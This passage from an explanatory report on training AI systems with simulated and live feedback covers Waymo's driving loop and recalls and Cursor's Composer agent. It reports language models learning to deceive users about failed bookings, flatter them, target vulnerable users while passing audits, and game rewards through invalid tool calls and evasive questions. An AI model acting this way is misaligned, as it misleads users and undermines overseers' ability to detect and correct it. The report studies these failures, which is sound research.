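The last mechanism needs no change in the world, only a score that is easier to raise than the quality it is supposed to measure. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on approval from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training, and repeated three steps:

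1. The model replies to simulated users.
2. Another language model, playing the users, gives some replies a thumbs up and others a thumbs down.
3. A training algorithm called KTO makes approved kinds of reply more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

| Setting | Starting situations | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | 76,800 | To encourage harmful habits in users who reward this |
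| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | 12,800 | To say that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | 25,600 | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | 12,800 | To agree strongly with the user, even on extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

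In these runs, every user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding them. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and behaved harmfully only with them. Random audits are less effective against such targeting. A sample of 100 conversations would include two of these users on average, and none 13% of the time. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, the model scored no differently from the original.

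Mixing in safety data did little to prevent the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful training conversations with another model worked better, but not reliably. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the incentive remained, and the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. Checking whether the ticket exists in the booking system would have removed the reward for lying, but not necessarily the reward for discouraging the user.

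The experiments involved no real users, and Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems. They also describe the setting with risky choices as unrealistic. The experiments therefore show that an agent trained on approval can learn to find and target a weakness in the feedback, but not how often this would happen with real customers.

### Later evidence on gamed feedback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something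 was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Cursor has also encountered reward gaming while training on live use.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competition for a simulated audience has similar effects. Two 8-billion-parameter language models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members who chose between competing texts, and the models trained on the winning texts. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm.

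The effect varied greatly. For the Qwen model, the share of social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. For the Llama model, it fell from 7.78% to 6.64% or lower. The paper's summary links a 6.3% gain in sales to a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% rise is also only from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more descriptions in 1,024, which could easily be chance.

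El and Zou also showed product descriptions to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version to the original in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. The model had therefore learned from a simulated audience to write descriptions that also appealed to real people. The comparison did not measure whether the descriptions misled them.

Agents can also learn tricks that work only in the simulator. When an agent in *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained with a simulated user whose replies hardly varied, its training reward stayed high while its ability to complete tasks declined. More varied replies reduced the problem. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes training runs in which robot policies partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned a high reward in the world model. It also reports that a world model's false predictions did less harm to training than one might expect.

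These results come from training inside a simulator without new real data to correct it. In Liu and colleagues' cube task, by contrast, refitting the world model to real rollouts seems to have removed an exploit. Refitting can work when the real outcome exposes the error. But if the score comes from users who approve of a false answer, real data will contain the same approval, and refitting the simulated users to that data will make them reproduce the approval more accurately.

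## Reports from companies that run such loops

Waymo and the coding-tool company Cursor have both described their training loops in some detail, including failures. Outsiders can learn more about the loops from the failures than from the successes, because so much changes between versions that they can rarely tell what caused an improvement.

### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo described its system in December 2025 and added details in August 2026. The system is built around a large base model, the Waymo Foundation Model, which has two components for processing sensor data. One combines camera, lidar and radar readings quickly enough for immediate reactions. The other is a slower vision-language model, trained with the help of Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on Waymo's own driving data, which handles scenes that need interpretation. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, this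 component can signal that the car should turn around, even if the lane is physically clear. A decoder uses the output of both components to predict what other road users will do and to propose paths for the car.

Waymo adapts this base model to three jobs. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator generates surroundings that react to the Driver, and the Critic evaluates the driving. The adapted models are too big to run in a car in real time, or to simulate and evaluate hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo therefore uses distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher" model.

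In the inner cycle, the Driver trains by reinforcement learning in the Simulator. The outer cycle starts from driverless trips on real roads:

1. The Critic flags poor driving in the logs. Riders and local communities also report problems.
2. Waymo generates better behaviour for the flagged events and adds it to the Driver's training data.
3. The retrained Driver repeats such situations in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the problem is gone.
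4. Waymo's safety framework, which combines several kinds of measurement with expert human judgment, determines whether the new version can go into service.

Neither account mentions a separate step for recalibrating the Simulator. New recordings may still improve it, because it comes from a base model trained partly on Waymo's driving data. But Waymo has not published a comparison of the Simulator's predictions before and after such an update, so its reports provide evidence about correcting a policy with deployment data but little about correcting a simulator.

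Waymo operates at a far larger scale than any academic experiment. By August 2026, its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and according to Waymo the Critic examines millions of road miles a week, as well as tens of billions in simulation. In December, Waymo reported less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. That figure reflects the whole service, including sensors, maps and the choice of where to drive. Waymo has published no ablation that removes the Simulator, the Critic or the feedback from real trips, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the safety record is due to simulation. Waymo's accounts also omit the Critic's error rates and how often its assessment of a repair is wrong on the road.

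### One base model for three jobs

Waymo warned in August that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". Yet the December account presents the shared base model behind the Driver, Simulator and Critic as a strength. Separate student models may still make the same errors. If the base model had learned to treat a gap between traffic cones as an open lane, the Driver might steer into it, the Simulator might show nothing wrong, and the Critic might give the manoeuvre a good score.

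The Critic is still likely to catch some of the Driver's mistakes because it has a different task and different training. When it examines a log, it can also use what happened after the decision, such as a worker running out of the way, which the Driver could not have known. Complaints from riders come from outside the system. A random audit of Waymo's drives could measure how much these differences help.

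As a further safeguard, a separate check in the car can block a planned path. Waymo calls this check independent, although it also uses AI. According to the December account, the base model's list of objects and road features makes such validation possible. If the check relies on the same list as the Driver, it can reject a path through a cone that the system has detected, but not one through a cone that the system has missed. The 2026 recalls involved both hazards that the cars failed to recognize and hazards that they recognized but handled badly.

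### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo gave this account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) places the event in San Antonio, Texas, during severe weather.

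Waymo responded the same day with weather rules and map changes that kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The form doesn't show whether the Critic, a remote operator or someone else first detected the event.

These restrictions were an interim remedy. NHTSA noted in its reply that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy, and it required an amended report. The restrictions may not have been enough. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

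Two months before the San Antonio event, Waymo had included a flooded street among the scenes that its new world model could generate. This demonstration shows that the Simulator can produce a flood, but not that the Driver had practised in such scenes or that any of them resembled a 40 mph road. The published facts therefore don't support the conclusion that training on simulated floods failed.

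The car had also detected the water, so more realistic pictures of floods would not have been enough to prevent the mistake. To learn to stop, the Driver would have needed a simulator that predicts when water makes a car lose control, or a critic that penalizes driving into water of unknown depth. A world model can generate convincing water without correctly predicting when a car will lose control in it. Training on simulated floods may still have prevented many similar mistakes without the public knowing. But the recall shows that a company can simulate a kind of danger and still deploy a policy that can't handle it.

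The interim remedy also introduces the selection bias described earlier, because cars that avoid flood-prone roads record fewer floods. Avoiding those roads is clearly the right choice for safety, but Waymo then needs closed test tracks, supervised drives or simulation to find out whether a later version of the Driver would stop at a flooded road.

### Closed freeway lanes

The second recall, in June 2026, concerned freeway construction zones and covered 3,871 vehicles. The table combines the dates from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with what CBS News reports about November.

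| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | New limits on freeway driving |
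| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the issue for the second time | Decision to recall |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated the software of all its driverless cars | Return to freeways from 25 June |
| November | Three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

People made the main decisions. Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviewed the events and restricted freeway driving, and the Safety Board requested more information before deciding on the recall. Neither the Simulator nor the Critic appears in the filing.

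It gives two causes for the events in May. Some cars failed to recognize the construction zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the recall, points out that the first looks like a perception problem and the second like a planning problem, though the car ends up in the same place either way. More pictures of cones might help with the first. For the second, the Driver needs practice in situations where it must weigh two dangers against each other, such as when the easiest way to avoid a slow lorry leads into the closed lane.

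The commentary also argues that no developer can list every rare situation in advance. Developers of driverless cars know about construction zones and road closures, but these can combine with speed, traffic and temporary signs to cause failures that training did not cover. The commentary recommends rebuilding each real failure as a set of scenes with different speeds, cone layouts and neighbouring vehicles, much as *World Engine* does. It also recommends running the repaired policy in other situations, because training on one kind of failure can make a policy less safe elsewhere. It cites researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan who call this the seesaw effect.

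The June update made cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones higher priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

### Failures after a repair

California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed its ban on 11 November, saying that the latest incidents had happened despite the corrective actions taken after those in May. Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide but continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488. The software for the intersections was already in place, but the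 remedy for the closed lanes was still in development, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

School buses are a similar case. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because some had passed school buses that were stopped with their red lights flashing. It said all affected cars had received the corrected software by November 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA began to investigate in November 2026 whether the correction had worked, because most of the recorded violations happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and not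 every violation leads to a citation.

If Waymo tested these corrections as its accounts describe, they passed the Critic's checks in the Simulator before some cars failed again on the road. This would be public evidence of a sim-to-real gap, or of a gap in the set of test scenes, in the situations that mattered most. The corrections may still have had an effect. The June filing gives dates for 13 events within six weeks, while the best-documented closure after the update involved three cars, more than four months later. But neither list is complete, and Waymo has not published how many closed lanes its cars handled correctly in either period, so nobody can calculate failure rates before and after the update.

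Counting cars also exaggerates the evidence. All the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so one unusual arrangement of cones can cause the same mistake several times in a day. The seven cars of 18 May might represent a single weakness.

### How Cursor learns from its users

Cursor first trains its coding agent, Composer, in simulation. The company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in copies of real programming sessions, with the same tools that the deployed agent uses. A computer can execute the agent's commands in these copies exactly as it would for a customer, but the user is much harder to simulate. Real requests are often vague, and the agent's work is useful only if the user accepts it.

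In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor also trains on live use. They acknowledge that research on simulated users is promising, but argue that any model of users adds its own errors, which training with real users avoids.

Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from sessions with the current version of its model and converts users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model and tests whether anything important has become worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts the next cycle. The speed matters because it keeps the data almost entirely from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps. Ross and Bagnell gave a similar reason for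 collecting data with the current policy, although Cursor updates the agent directly in this part of its training and has no simulator to refit.

In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time, this training improved Composer 1.5 on three measures:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message | −3.13% |
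| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Cursor's test is better evidence than Waymo offers for any single step, because it compares versions on real users at the same time. But Cursor gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals, and it does not say whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. If 10% of users had sent a dissatisfied message before, a relative fall of 3.13% would leave 9.7%, while a fall of 3.13 points would leave 6.9%. The test also can't show whether training on live data helped more than an equal amount of further training in simulation would have.

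A company with many users can measure small effects. Suppose half of all edits survived before the training, and the training raised this by a relative 2.28%, to 51.1%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 30,000 edits from each version, or more if many came from the same users. A popular programming tool can collect these quickly, whereas the robot experiments described earlier had 30 trials per policy.

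### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad scores during live training. The first was to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it would probably fail. Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid call, so Composer was not penalized for those failures.

The problem arose because a seemingly harmless data-cleaning rule removed the broken calls from the training data. On a hard task, most proper attempts fail, and each failure makes similar attempts less probable. The broken calls probably never lost probability in this way because they had been removed, so their share grew even though they earned no reward. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

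The second exploit was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it received no penalty for code it had not written. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, but the reward never gave Composer an incentive to stop asking, and the number of edits would have fallen steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

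This second case also affects how to read the A/B test. An agent that attempts only easy edits will have a larger share of them survive, even if it does less useful work. The share of surviving edits would be more informative alongside the number attempted, which the published results omit.

Jackson and colleagues think that reward gaming is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In simulation, an agent that cheats just gets a higher score, while real users who need working code will object. The team describes each attempted exploit as a kind of bug report. This is convincing for failures that users notice and dislike, but less so for flattery, which users may reward, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. And Cursor discovered the flood of questions by watching how often the agent edited code, which a developer can also do in simulation. In Composer 2's simulated training,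 for instance, the developers saw the model leave long chains of reasoning in code comments or stop using any tool except the terminal, and added rewards to discourage such habits.

### The case for simulation first

Live training works for Cursor partly because most mistakes do little harm, since a programmer can reject a bad edit. Passengers in a self-driving car can't undo its mistakes. One couple told CBS News that they had expected to die when their Waymo sped up among construction signs in May, with police in pursuit.

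The other advantage of simulation is that it supplies rare events. The Chinese company Baidu, whose driverless taxis operate in 28 cities, tests each version of its software for more than 700,000 km with a safety operator on board. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) quotes the head of Baidu's world-model team as saying that a version reaches passengers only if no dangerous situation occurs over that distance. Passing this test shows only, with 95% confidence, that such situations occur less than once in about 230,000 km. To show that a type of accident happens less than once in 100 million km, Baidu would have to drive each version 300 million km without one, which is close to the 350 million km its cars have driven in total.

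Baidu also argues that nobody can schedule a child running into a real road or repeat the event exactly for two versions of a policy. Its world model, Apollo World, is meant to make such tests possible in simulation, with traffic that reacts to the car. As with importance sampling, estimating a crash rate from these tests would require knowing how often each danger occurs on real roads.

World Labs, which develops world models and took over the robotics-simulation firm SceniX in July 2026, makes the strongest claims for this approach in robotics. Its method reconstructs a real task as an interactive simulation, then varies the objects, lighting, physics and camera position to create thousands of versions. The company reports in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) that robots learned complex manipulation tasks this way with "zero real-world training data" and then worked for hours on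 real hardware. It also reports that simulated tests predicted which policies would do better on the robot and where they would fail.

"Zero" refers to the policy's own training. To build the simulation, World Labs first records the real robot, its sensors, the objects and demonstrations of the task. World Labs is therefore claiming that real data can be more valuable for building a simulator than for training a policy directly. This is plausible for a task like packing boxes, where engineers can measure the relevant objects in advance, but harder to apply to a city, where the next unusual road closure may not have happened yet.

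### The case for live data

Waymo runs one of the largest driving simulators in the world but says nothing can replace driverless miles. It argues that a car with nobody behind the wheel runs into problems that human drivers and simulations would hide. For example, a test driver who steers around a badly marked closure prevents the failure that engineers need to see. The recalls support this argument, since real trips revealed the problems with both the flood and the cone-marked lanes. They also show a drawback of learning this way, because the failures happened on public roads.

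Each company's position matches what it has to sell. Cursor has many users, and World Labs builds simulated worlds. Waymo published its August lessons to counter the idea that better AI models could replace years of road experience. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* also observes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour the company with the longest head start, and adds that rapid progress in AI could still prove Waymo wrong.

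The companies combine the two approaches. Waymo trains in simulation on problems found in real traffic. Cursor trains in simulated sessions before it trains on live ones, and it tests new versions partly on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work. These tasks have a median description of 390 characters and require changes to 181 lines of code, while two widely used public benchmarks have descriptions of 1,185 to 3,055 characters and require changes to 7 to 10 lines. Copying real requests brings some of their vagueness into the simulation, but the simulation still lacks users' reactions to the results.

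It is still unclear how much each source of data adds when the other is already available. Cursor could test this by training one copy of Composer on live sessions and another for just as long in simulated ones, then randomly assigning users to one or the other. A similar comparison on public roads would be much slower and riskier for Waymo, but it could do one retrospectively. It could train one Driver with a given month's flagged events and another without them, then test both in simulation on the failures its cars encountered in the following months.
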